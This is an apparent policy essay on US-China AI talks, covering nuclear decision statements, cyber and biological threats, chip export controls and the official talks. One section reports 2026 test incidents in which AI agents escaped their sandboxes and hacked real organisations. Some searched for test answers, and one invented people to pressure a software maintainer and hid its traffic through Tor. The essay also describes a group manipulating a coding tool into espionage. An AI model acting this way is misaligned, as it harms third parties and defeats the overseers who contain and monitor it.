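| Date | Who | What people must control |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | France, the United Kingdom and the United States | All actions critical to "informing and executing" nuclear decisions |
| April 2024 | The Brookings–Tsinghua experts | The "final decision to use nuclear weapons" |
| May 2024 | Dean, for the State Department | Decisions on deploying nuclear weapons |
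| November 2024 | Biden and Xi | "The decision to use nuclear weapons" |

The presidents' version is closer to the experts' version than to the broader Western text of 2022. But it is just as close to Dean's request, and two governments that struggle to agree would probably settle on the narrowest version anyway.

In the same April 2024 article, Brookings listed other points on which the experts agreed, including that all AI-enabled weapons should operate under appropriate human oversight or control and comply with the laws of war. Neither point appears in either government's account of Lima. The presidents took the one item from the experts' list that American officials had been pressing on China separately. The case for the dialogue's influence would be much stronger if they had taken one that only the experts were promoting.

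## Cyber and biological threats as shared dangers

Hass and Edelman expect the next useful talks to address what third parties might do with AI, whereas the Lima statement dealt with what the two governments might do with their own weapons. In Geneva, Hass put attacks on critical infrastructure first, meaning power grids, hospitals, banks and water systems. Edelman added biological weapons.

### Why these two, and why non-state actors

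The order owed a lot to timing. On 7 April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown flaws in software, and that it would not release the model to the public. MacCarthy and Schonander call this the turning point for restarting official talks on AI. Hospitals and banks in both countries run much of the same software, so a flaw often affects both. Anthropic set up a project to help selected organisations protect their systems, and by July the project had 150 members in 15 countries. None was Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to the model. Beijing had good reason to want talks because it faced the same danger without the same help.

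Biology had less urgency that spring, when, as Edelman remarked, people were reading a great deal about AI and hacking.

Hass stresses non-state actors in both cyber and biological threats, and he expects progress where the two countries find "mutual vulnerability". Threats from criminals and terrorists are the easiest for two rivals to discuss, because neither has to accuse the other or give up a weapon. Deterrence is also weaker against these groups than against governments, because a terrorist cell has no cities or export industries to lose.

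The governments also use similar language in public. After the May summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of best practices for keeping non-state actors away from powerful models. In July, the chair's statement at a big AI conference in Shanghai called for cooperation against terrorists, extremists and international criminals who abuse AI. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, cites that statement and calls misuse by non-state actors "the clearest opportunity for early cooperation".

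### Attacks need less skill

Criminals have usually needed expert help to break into a well-defended company. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how far AI can replace that help. For *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December, AISI staff built a simulated company network with no deliberate way in and reviewed the security of its design. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. The quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

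The model had three advantages that a real intruder would not have. AISI had switched off the safeguards that block such requests in the public version, no security team was watching the network, and a mistake in the set-up gave the model a head start.

But safeguards limit misuse only of the models that have them. OpenAI expects other developers' models, including open-source ones that anyone can download and modify, to reach comparable abilities soon. Open-source models will be an awkward subject for the talks, because Chinese developers release almost all their models as open source and would see American pressure to stop as an attack on their business.

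Criminals have started using less powerful AI tools. In May 2026 Google reported the first hacking group it had seen using an AI-generated program to exploit a previously unknown flaw, according to eWeek's *Google Reports First AI-Built Zero-Day Exploit as Cyber Model Fears Grow*. The program could get around multi-factor authentication, the extra check many websites make after a password. Another intruder, who Google suspects was after money, used an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and some written instructions to compromise thousands of login credentials in under six hours, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026).

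### Nine days without an answer

On Saturday 11 July 2026, AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts a very large public collection of AI models and data. Over the weekend they gathered credentials and spread through several of its internal systems. The company's staff detected and stopped the intrusion, partly by using AI themselves. They reported it to the police and told the public on 16 July.

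When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it knew that an autonomous AI system had caused the incident, but not whose system it was. The company thought someone might have tricked a commercial model into helping or used a downloadable model without restrictions. Both explanations were wrong. OpenAI had been testing how well several of its models could hack, and the models had found a way onto the internet and searched for the answers to the test.

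OpenAI's staff noticed odd activity in their systems on 19 July, linked it to Hugging Face on 20 July and announced it the next day. By then nine days had passed since the break-in, and it was the company responsible, rather than the victim, that had traced it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one of its teams had seen in late May that agents were reaching the internet against the rules. But the managers who dealt with a related security problem in early July didn't understand how serious it was.

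Three other American companies disclosed similar incidents within about two months.

| Whose models | What they entered | How it came out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face | Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July; OpenAI identified its models on 21 July |
| Anthropic | Outside organisations' systems, in four incidents | Anthropic searched its records after OpenAI's announcement and disclosed three cases on 30 July and one in September |
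| Meta | One company | Meta confirmed it on 5 August |
| Google | Three companies, in May | The Wall Street Journal reported it in September and Google confirmed it |

Most of these incidents began with a human mistake, and only OpenAI's models had to find a flaw to get out. *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (Reuters, 2026) attributes the Meta and Anthropic cases to configuration errors that left models connected to the internet. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) gives a similar explanation for Google's case.

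Victims of cyber incidents don't always notice them. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs for *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It had reached two of the three organisations concerned, and neither had detected anything, although the earliest of these cases dated from April. In another case, a model published a malicious software package that 15 real computers downloaded and ran within about an hour.

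In July Anthropic thought that its models had attacked real systems because they believed they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models had been too ready to dismiss evidence that the systems were real, and had pursued their task recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done. Anthropic needed more than a month to correct its explanation even with full records of every step, and a foreign government with only a few log files would be much worse at working out the cause.

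The most awkward case for diplomats involved AISI itself. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. One agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project, invented several people to press its maintainer to accept the code, and used Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. A security service would expect false identities and hidden traffic from foreign spies. If a Chinese company had run that project and its investigators had managed to trace the attack, they would have correctly identified a British government institute as the source but wrongly concluded that it intended the attack.

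It isn't clear whether newer models will behave better. In Anthropic's simulations, two later models did something seriously harmful about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for the model that published the malicious package. But AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models.

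### When a failure looks like an attack

Xiao warned in June that governments may struggle to tell a malfunction from an attack. In September she added that officials would have "limited time and information", and that if they retaliated before they had an explanation, an accident would become a security crisis.

The July dates suggest how this might go. If the models had belonged to a laboratory in Hangzhou and had entered an American water company's network, investigators would have seen an intruder exploiting unknown flaws and spreading quickly, much as they would expect from a skilled state team, and they would have traced the traffic to China. Officials in Beijing would have truthfully denied knowing about it, because the laboratory hadn't noticed yet. The real explanation would have come on the ninth day, when it would have sounded like an excuse. The two governments could use the incident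 channel they agreed on in September to share such an explanation, but only after someone had found it.

Governments have been more patient than this story suggests. In 2017 the malicious software NotPetya caused billions of dollars of damage around the world, and the United States and Britain took about eight months to blame Russia publicly. Washington then imposed sanctions but made no visible counter-attack. None of the 2026 incidents is known to have set one government against another. A nine-day delay is probably tolerable in ordinary times. Xiao's argument is much stronger for a standoff, such as one over Taiwan, when each military expects the other to begin with a cyberattack and a president may have hours to decide.

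### Why biology is harder to discuss

In the June collection by Xiao and colleagues, Xiao bases her account of the biological danger on the International AI Safety Report, which more than 100 experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. In her summary, AI is speeding up medical research but might also make harmful misuse technically easier, so that small groups or even individuals could do what only advanced state laboratories could do before. The 2026 edition of the report adds that several developers put extra safeguards on new models in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons.

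"Couldn't rule out" is a fairly weak finding, since an attacker also needs materials and practical skill, and the report's experts find it hard to judge how much of an obstacle these still are. The evidence on hacking is much better because researchers can let a model attack a simulated network 12 times and count the successes, but nobody can run the equivalent experiment with a disease. Governments therefore have to decide how seriously to take a danger that could be enormous but that they can't measure well.

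The Chinese experts take the danger seriously. In the same collection, Sun Chenghao lists biosecurity and AI's usefulness to terrorist organisations among the problems no country can solve alone, and proposes that the two countries see themselves as "co-risk bearers". In September, Xiao named biological misuse and AI-enabled hacking as the logical places to start official cooperation on non-state actors.

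Edelman still called it "a pretty tall order" for Trump and Xi to discuss the subject. The only reason he gave was its sensitivity, but there are several in recent history. Officials in each country have suggested that the other's laboratories released the virus that caused COVID-19. Both countries belong to the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons but has no inspectors, and the State Department has repeatedly questioned whether China complies. A president who raised the risk of bioterrorism could easily start an argument about the other government's own pathogen research.

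Specialists can cooperate on biological risks more easily than governments can. In 2021 scientists from Tianjin University and Johns Hopkins University, working with an international association of science academies, produced guidelines for codes of conduct in biological research. They didn't have to settle where the pandemic came from or explain what either country's military laboratories do. If AI and biology gets onto the official agenda, a technical working group seems a better place to discuss it than a summit.

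### The two governments also attack each other

The US and Chinese governments both employ some of the best hackers, which makes it difficult to treat hackers as a common enemy. Xiao's categories, taken from the International AI Safety Report, make this easy to miss. She describes the first as misuse by non-state actors, but the report calls it malicious use, which includes malicious use by states.

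At the Sunnylands summit that Edelman recalls, in June 2013, Obama complained about the theft of American companies' secrets. That same week, newspapers had begun to publish documents from Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), about American surveillance around the world, so Chinese officials could reply that their country was a victim too. In May 2014, US prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, and Beijing suspended a joint working group on cyber issues.

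The two presidents nevertheless reached an agreement in September 2015, during the state visit that Hass helped to run. Each government promised not to conduct or knowingly support the online theft of trade secrets and other intellectual property to give its own companies a commercial advantage. They also agreed to answer each other's requests for help with cybercrime and to set up a hotline for problems with those requests. The promise did not cover ordinary espionage, so either country could still steal the other's government secrets without breaking it.

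The evidence on compliance is mixed. In June 2016 the American security firm FireEye reported a sharp fall in successful intrusions by 72 groups it suspected of working from China or in China's interests. But the fall had started in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise. The criminal charges, the threat of sanctions and Xi's reorganisation of the military may have had more to do with it, and some groups had probably just become better at hiding. By November 2018 a senior NSA official, Rob Joyce, was saying publicly that China had gone back on the deal. The next month prosecutors charged two more Chinese hackers with a long campaign against American and foreign companies. At best, the agreement helped reduce one kind of theft for a couple of years, while Washington was also applying pressure.

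Attacks on infrastructure challenge Hass's choice of topic more directly. In February 2024 American agencies said that Chinese state hackers, known as Volt Typhoon, had hidden in the networks of energy, water, transport and communications companies so that they could disrupt those services in a conflict. China denies this and has made its own accusations, including a detailed one in 2022 that the NSA had hacked a university in Xi'an. The UN expert group of 2015 proposed a norm that states should not damage each other's critical infrastructure, and neither country has renounced it.

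AI is now part of this contest. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that manipulated the company's coding tool, Claude Code, into attacking about 30 organisations worldwide. The group succeeded in a few cases, and the AI did 80 to 90% of the practical work. Anthropic said with "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the group.

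Outsiders can't check that conclusion. The security blog mbgsec (2025) complained that Anthropic had published no technical data that would let others investigate. It also asked why Chinese spies would use an American company's tool when they had plenty of Chinese models, though the American tool may simply have worked better. A Chinese official who wanted to reject the accusation could use both points, and the two governments would face the same dispute over any evidence that one passed to the other.

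The record is a good reason to distrust a general promise not to attack. It is a weaker reason to reject cooperation against third parties, because a government that spies on its rival still suffers when criminals shut down its hospitals.

It is harder to say who counts as a third party. The two men charged in December 2018 worked for a private company in Tianjin and, according to prosecutors, acted in association with China's Ministry of State Security. An American request for help against a "criminal" group could go to the ministry that uses the group. Chinese officials could suspect the same of American contractors.

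### What they could tell each other

Information about a country's own accidents is probably the easiest to share. The exchange of best practices that MacCarthy and Schonander recommend would include methods for testing dangerous abilities and for keeping models inside a secure environment. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI have already published much of what they learned in 2026, so American and British officials could discuss it with Chinese colleagues without revealing anything new. Comparable accounts from Chinese developers would be very useful to Washington. For biology, the two sides could say which abilities they test for and what happens when a model fails, but keep the test questions secret because they might help an attacker.

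Sharing information about software flaws is more difficult. Xiao proposes that the two governments notify each other of AI vulnerabilities, but intelligence services collect flaws to exploit them, and they lose that ability when they report one. Either country can also use a notice against the other in their wider rivalry. In 2026 a Chinese national database listed what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and the technology company Alibaba banned its staff from using Claude.

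A simpler way to handle flaws in ordinary software is to report them to the company that makes it. OpenAI did this with the previously unknown flaw its models had used to escape. Once the software's maker releases a patch, every customer in China or the United States can install it without the two governments having to trust each other.

Help can also cross the border in other ways without an agreement. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the July attack with commercial AI models, the models' safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Its staff instead used GLM-5.2, a free model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Sherman (2026) argues in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that a ban on Chinese models would have denied an American company the tool it needed for its defence. He also accepts that such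 models could contain hidden backdoors.

Xiao treats the episode as a lesson in the importance of international cooperation. That is a slight overstatement, because Hugging Face downloaded the model and ran it on its own machines, and nobody in China had to do anything.

Xiao also suggests listing kinds of infrastructure that deserve protection and drawing up voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activity. The lists would have to use general categories such as "hospitals", because naming particular hospitals and their networks would help an attacker. Agreement on power grids would be harder, since each military may want to keep the option of attacking them, so the governments could start with facilities that neither has much reason to attack.

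Reports about criminals fall in between. The 2015 agreement already provided for requests about cybercrime, and once an attack was over, a government could pass on the addresses and programs the gang had used. Doing so would reveal something about what its security services can detect, but much less than a live warning would.

The most valuable message would be a quick admission that a system had escaped. It would also be the hardest to send, because the sender would have to confess to losing control and might reveal how powerful its unreleased models were. OpenAI made such an admission in July. In its first statement on the break-in, OpenAI (2026), it told everyone, including its Chinese competitors, that it had a model "even more capable" than the one it was selling.

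## The case for talking to a rival, and the case against

OpenAI could admit, without first asking what China would do in return, that its models had escaped. Governments find such one-sided admissions harder, and people who favour US–China talks on AI have to explain what two countries that distrust each other would gain from talking.

### Talking without trust

On the Brookings podcast, Edelman bases the case for talking on mutual interest instead of trust. He gave an example a week earlier in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI 'race'?* (2026). If a plane went down, or an anti-aircraft system with some AI in it did something unexpected, and nobody could explain to the other government what happened, a war might follow that neither side wants.

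Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, shares Meserole's worry that if the two countries don't talk, leaders who know nothing about the other's testing will assume it has given up on safety in order to win. Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology at the Carnegie Endowment in Washington, doesn't expect American officials to take Chinese officials at their word. But he thinks a long conversation often shows whether the other side has thought hard about a danger and worked on safeguards, which would make the Americans more confident about what the Chinese understand, though not about what they intend.

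Other supporters see talks as a way to study a competitor. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports the views of former American officials at an event in San Francisco that July. Jeannette Chu, formerly the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, said that talking is how Americans learn where China is going with AI and what its successes and failures are. She asked whether Americans really wanted to lose the ability to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it".

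Chinese officials can read that too, and they have the same reason to attend. If both sides come to find the other's weaknesses, both will hide their own.

Some useful information gets through anyway, if the earlier nuclear talks are a guide. Santoro and Gromoll (2020), in *On the Value of Nuclear Dialogue with China*, review the track 1.5 talks on nuclear weapons that ran from 2004 to 2019. Both men took part and Santoro helped organise them, so they are not neutral judges. They recall that the Americans could tell which US plans worried Beijing most, such as missile defences for Japan and South Korea, and that the Chinese participants in time revealed which subjects their government was still arguing about.

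### A game with two players

A small game makes the argument about worst-case assumptions precise. Two countries are each about to deploy a new AI system. Each must choose whether to test it carefully or rush it out, without seeing what the other does. All the numbers are invented, and higher numbers are better for the country making the choice.

If both countries test, each gets 3, because both have reliable systems and neither is behind. If one tests while the other rushes, the one that tests gets 0 and the one that rushes gets 2, because it is ahead but its system may fail. If both rush, each gets 1.

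Let *p* be the chance that the rival tests. Testing is then worth 3*p* on average, and rushing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Testing is better only if 3*p* is greater than 1 + *p*, so *p* must be above one half. A country that puts the chance at 40% should rush (1.4 against 1.2), while one that puts it at 60% should test (1.8 against 1.6). So a conversation that raised both countries' estimates from 40% to 60% would lead both to test, without a treaty or inspectors.

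But a promise to test isn't enough to make the conversation credible. Even a country that plans to rush does better if its rival tests, because its payoff is 2 instead of 1. So a country would promise to test whether or not it meant to, and its rival can learn nothing from the promise. The game theorist Robert Aumann made this point about a similar game in 1990. Evidence is more convincing if a careless country would struggle to produce it, and the dialogue's early memos on how AI fails were an attempt to provide such evidence.

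If the reward for rushing ahead of a careful rival rises from 2 to 4, because a lead in AI might be worth more than a reliable system, rushing is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, which is always one point more than testing. Each country then rushes even if it is certain that the other will test, and both end up with 1 when they could have had 3. Talk without verification doesn't change this, because the choice no longer depends on what either country believes about the other. Inspections could change it. If inspectors caught every country that rushed and the penalty was two points, rushing would score 2 or −1, and testing would score higher whatever the other country did.

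Sheehan has a different situation in mind, which he calls "AI safety in parallel", where each country tests because dangerous AI threatens its own security, whatever the other does. Changing only the 0 in the original numbers to a 2 represents this, because a country that tests while its rival rushes is at least safer from its own system. Testing is then worth 2 + *p* and rushing 1 + *p*, so testing is always the better choice.

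| Situation | Testing pays, if the rival tests / rushes | Rushing pays, if the rival tests / rushes | Better choice | What talk can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual caution | 3 / 0 | 2 / 1 | Test if the rival probably will | Change both choices, if it is credible |
| Decisive lead | 3 / 0 | 4 / 1 | Always rush | Nothing without verification |
| Danger at home | 3 / 2 | 2 / 1 | Always test | Help each side test better |

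Which of these fits AI probably depends on the subject. Misuse by criminals and terrorists looks most like danger at home, since a model that helps someone make a pathogen threatens the country that built it. China's own actions are some evidence for this. Over the past four years, without any agreement, it has introduced compulsory registration and testing of AI models, though Sheehan notes that the early rules mainly aimed to control information online. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, adds that Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the lab's results were similar to his company's.

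With AI weapons, each side has some reason to be cautious if the other is. An unreliable weapon can kill the troops who use it, so a commander has reason to wait for the tests, unless the enemy seems about to deploy first. A lead in the most advanced models may be decisive, and if so, talks help least where the stakes are highest. That depends on how much a lead of a few months is worth.

### Is it a race?

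The dispute over whether to call AI a race is largely about that number. Doug Burgum, the US interior secretary, has said the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent talks about keeping America's lead. Hass played clips of both on the June episode of the Brookings podcast and asked his guests whether "race" was the right word.

Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow who studies Chinese technology, said no, because it "flattens everything". Like Lu Chuanying, he contrasts American companies' pursuit of AGI with China's effort to put AI into factories, hospitals and government offices. Edelman agreed. He thinks people in both countries use the word to advance their own aims, but that Americans more often use it to justify policies they already wanted, whereas in China it is more deeply built into policy. In Geneva he called "arms race" an unhelpful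 frame.

Five weeks later Chan used the word "race" himself. He opened Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* (2026), an episode about a new Chinese model called Kimi K3 that had impressed Silicon Valley, by saying that there was "arguably a bigger AI race going on" than the one between OpenAI and Anthropic, meaning the race between the United States and China. He may have changed his mind, or he may just have wanted a good opening line.

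Others object to what the word "race" is used to justify. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin, a technology executive, calls the claim that China will win if the United States slows down "complete BS". An article in The Wire China describes the contest to reach AGI as one between American companies, which use the prospect of Chinese AGI to justify it. Xiao Qian argued in May that talk of a race works against safety and deepens mistrust, according to the newsletter *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

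In a race, whoever comes first takes the prize, which is the 4 in the game. If most of the benefit comes from spreading AI through an economy over many years, a short lead is worth less and the 2 is more realistic. Guest and Williams point to two formal models whose results depend on a similar question. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that competition becomes more dangerous when the competitors know more about each other's capabilities. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager later found that this holds only if a small lead makes a competitor much more likely to win. Someone who believes that AI is a race therefore has more reason to worry about talks that reveal how advanced each side is, though not necessarily about talks on how carefully each side tests.

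Chan's argument is convincing for robots and hospital software, but less so for security. On the same June episode, he said the United States should keep its lead in cyber capabilities, and that the country would be in trouble if China were first to have a model like Mythos and could try it out on American defences. So he thinks being first matters a good deal in at least one field, even though he rejects the word.

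### Does Beijing only want chips?

In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, Chris McGuire makes the most detailed case against expecting much from Beijing. McGuire, who led AI policy towards China on Biden's National Security Council, thinks the Chinese government sees a safety dialogue as a way to get the technology it needs to catch up.

His main evidence is the official meeting in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans sent technical experts, and the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about export controls. The Diplomat's *Striking a Balance* (2024) also reported that Beijing had expressed frustration with the controls. Two years later Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, met Communist Party advisers, heads of AI laboratories and security strategists in China. He wrote in Townhall that their complaints always came in the same order, starting with export controls.

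McGuire doesn't think better diplomacy would fix this. He estimates that China is eight months behind and believes it can close the gap, so it fears falling further behind more than it fears terrorists with AI. China would treat any limit on its AI as arms control, which leading Chinese military strategists have described as a "struggle" that great powers use to protect their advantages. He argues that American and Soviet negotiators made no progress until the Cuban Missile Crisis frightened their leaders, and that China's leaders have no such memory. He also argues that nobody could verify an agreement. He considers the Lima statement sensible but doubts the two countries would give up AI in any other military field.

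McGuire believes the game's decisive-lead numbers apply, and he wants to change the numbers rather than the beliefs. He wants Washington to close the gaps in its export controls to extend its lead to 18 or 24 months. He thinks Beijing would then fear American AI enough to accept limits on both sides, and would be too worried about being caught to cheat.

MacCarthy and Schonander reply that McGuire is treating the talks as an arms-control negotiation. In the exchange of methods they propose, neither side gives anything up and there is no promise to verify. That is a good answer for hacking and bioterrorism, where each country has its own reasons to test. But it doesn't help with the most advanced models if each country wants the lead more than safety, and there his pessimism seems justified.

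His remedy is less convincing. A country two years behind might cut more corners, because it could spare less time for testing. It might also lose interest in talking. Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* quotes Paul Triolo, a technology analyst at the consultancy DGA Group, who raised the second objection to a similar proposal from Anthropic. He wrote that technical talks on safety will become harder if Washington publicly treats Chinese progress as the product of theft and loopholes.

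McGuire, however, would accept a dialogue confined to safety, provided that Washington tightened its controls at the same time. He and his critics mostly disagree about what the United States should do outside the talks.

### Chips for safety

Some people favor a bargain known as "chips for safety", in which the United States would ease its controls on advanced AI chips if China promised stronger safety measures. According to The Wire China, Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist and fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, argued in a New York Times article that the controls had failed and that the two countries needed an agreement on AI safety like the American–Soviet ones on nuclear weapons. He told The Wire China that the controls were "an act of aggression" and that Washington should be willing to compromise on them.

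If Mallaby is right that the controls don't work, Washington would give up very little by trading them away. Chan said on the June podcast that he thinks the controls are slowing Chinese companies now by limiting the computing power they can use for training, but are also pushing China to build its own chip industry. That could be a reason to trade the controls away soon, before they lose their value, but it also makes their removal worth less to Beijing. MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) reports that the presidents did not discuss the chip controls in May, partly because Beijing had become less anxious for relief as it moved towards self-sufficiency. That also counts somewhat against McGuire's claim that chips are what Beijing wants from talks.

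Singer and Sheehan both favour talks but reject trading chips for safety promises. Sheehan argues that making AI safe is a difficult, changing problem that takes people who really want to solve it, and that officials who test models only in exchange for chips will do it badly. If that is all Beijing offers, he says, the Americans should walk away. MacCarthy and Schonander also want to keep chips and safety separate. They say Washington shouldn't trade one for the other or use safety talks to hold back Chinese models.

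The game also gives reason to doubt the bargain. If untested AI is mainly a danger at home, China will test anyway, and the United States would gain nothing by trading chips for testing. If a lead is decisive, China would have reason to take the chips and rush ahead. The bargain makes most sense if inspectors can check the safety measures, but even then China could drop its safety rules in a day, after receiving chips that the United States could not take back.

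Bessent suggested in May that the talks were possible only because the United States was ahead. But his government's chip policy is looser than McGuire's. In January it approved limited sales to China of the H200, one of Nvidia's most powerful AI chips, while holding back more advanced designs.

### The Chinese complaint

Many Chinese experts think Washington is the side that mixes safety with competition. Xiao complained in September that Washington wants to discuss shared dangers while treating China's most advanced AI as a strategic threat and expanding sanctions and export controls. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that Cai Cuihong of Fudan University said in May that China could exchange methods for testing models and reporting incidents, but would not accept being "folded passively" into rules that the United States had written alone.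 She also warned against using safety as an excuse to restrict civilian AI, open-source models or scientific exchange.

They have a point. According to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, the United States hosted a network of government AI safety institutes in San Francisco a few months after the Geneva meeting and didn't invite China. Washington has also put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to the organisations named on it. The academy is one of Washington's more likely partners because it has taken part in the scientists' safety dialogues.

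Proposals to limit both countries meet the same suspicion. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called on the United States to coordinate with China on slowing AI development. Their call came across in China as an American attempt to stay ahead, according to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026), and a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called the American debate "fear-mongering". Trump had no interest in a slowdown either, and wrote that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president.

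McGuire answers the general complaint by saying that the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over nuclear weapons without ever helping each other build them. That is a reasonable defence of chip controls, but a poor one of measures that keep out the scientists who would cooperate. Xiao says Chinese and American researchers now have few chances to meet, and that some need to know that taking part won't make it harder for them to travel later.

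One of Xiao's requests, a modest one, is that governments avoid new sanctions immediately before a round of talks. American officials might worry that Beijing could then delay sanctions simply by scheduling meetings. Xiao also criticises her own side, because by September Beijing had not publicly said what it wanted from the official talks, which left Washington to propose much of the agenda.

### Who can speak freely?

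That kind of public criticism from a Chinese participant bears on another objection, that Chinese experts are less independent of their government than American ones. An American professor can call US policy foolish and keep her job. If her Chinese counterpart can only repeat the official position, the Americans are sharing their real thoughts with people who can't do the same.

This was true of the nuclear talks at first. Santoro and Gromoll remember Chinese participants arriving with stilted talking points, especially on Taiwan. The two Chinese host organisations had links to the armed forces and the foreign ministry. The conversation became frank only after the same people had been meeting for three to five years. From the late 2000s, members of the Chinese delegation regularly disagreed with each other in front of the Americans, who learned a lot from it. Small groups and role-playing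 also helped.

Closeness to government can also be useful, because a well-connected expert has a better idea of what Beijing will accept. The difference between the Chinese and American experts is also one of degree. DefenseScoop described the experts from both countries at the separate 2024 meeting in Thailand as having close government ties.

But participants who speak frankly may still be unable to change policy. After Obama and Xi met at Sunnylands in 2013, many of the Chinese participants said they would recommend moving to official nuclear talks. Beijing never agreed. The United States suspended the series in 2019, after the Chinese side had been unable to host rounds in Beijing for two years and had begun sending lower-ranking people. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue faces the same uncertainty about whether experts' views reach leaders.

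China also publishes much less about its military AI than the United States does, as Schneider pointed out at the Brookings webinar. Chinese participants can prepare by reading the Pentagon's directives, while the Americans have little to read and depend on what they hear in the talks. The nuclear talks were similarly unequal, and Santoro and Gromoll admit that the United States gave more information than it received. But most of what it gave was already public, and what it received was not available anywhere else. They conclude that China gained more information, but that what the United States learned was more significant.

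This makes the objection a reason to attend, since Americans who can't read China's policies at home have more to learn from meeting the people who know them. But the Americans also have few documents they can use to check what they are told.

### Leaks, and talk in place of action

Talks about safety can also help a rival build better AI. Guest and Williams give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. The method makes a model easier to control, which is good for safety but also makes the model more useful to an army. They add that a participant might reveal secrets on purpose, believing that this builds trust.

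Sheehan would judge each technique by how much it improves a model's safety compared with its capability. If one makes a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, he would want even an adversary to use it. Nobody can measure such percentages reliably, so the rule works only when one effect is clearly much larger than the other. Singer says neither side should explain how its testers try to get models to disclose sensitive data, or share specialist knowledge in fields such as biology. The risk of giving away too much is probably smaller in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue than in a meeting of engineers.

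A final worry is that meetings will replace action. The nuclear series ran for 15 years without leading to official talks, though it was cheap. CGSR, a research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, puts the Pentagon's spending on it at about $5 million, or roughly $330,000 a year. A government would do much more harm if it delayed its own safety rules while waiting for a rival to agree. Sheehan's approach guards against such delays, because he expects the most important decisions to happen within each country and wants neither to wait for the other. He accepts that this approach may not be enough if the technology becomes much more dangerous.

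Ending talks also has drawbacks. When the Pentagon stopped paying in 2019, the series was, in CGSR's words, "essentially the only game in town". Its American participants lost a rare chance to hear from officers of China's nuclear missile force, some of whom had at first sat silently against the back wall but later presented papers.

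## The official talks, from Geneva in 2024 to Shenzhen in 2026

The nuclear series never turned into official talks, but the two governments did hold official talks on AI. Biden and Xi agreed to them at Woodside in November 2023. The first meeting, and the only one under Biden, took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. DefenseScoop (2024) called it the first product of the Woodside agreement.

### Two delegations with different subjects

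Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department led an American team of technical experts. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led a Chinese team that MacCarthy and Schonander describe as political and foreign policy officials. They write that the meeting was about military uses of AI but drifted into political and trade complaints.

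The two governments' summaries of the meeting emphasized different subjects. Washington reported a candid exchange on AI safety and said it had raised China's misuse of the technology. Beijing objected to American restrictions on its AI industry and wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for governing AI. Specialists sent to compare testing methods can do nothing about chip sanctions, so they are poorly matched with diplomats who want the sanctions lifted and have little to say about testing.

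On the Brookings podcast, Hass blames poor preparation for this "shambolic" meeting. McGuire's explanation is that Beijing was mainly after chips. This is less encouraging, because if it is right, more preparation would only have exposed the disagreement sooner. That would still have been useful, since the governments could have taken chips off the agenda in advance or decided not to meet.

Going by his remarks, the next attempt can be judged on whether the two sides agree on an agenda beforehand and whether they have something to show by the presidents' September meeting. For the meeting, he asked only for "some semblance of progress".

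### From Beijing to a bank in Manhattan

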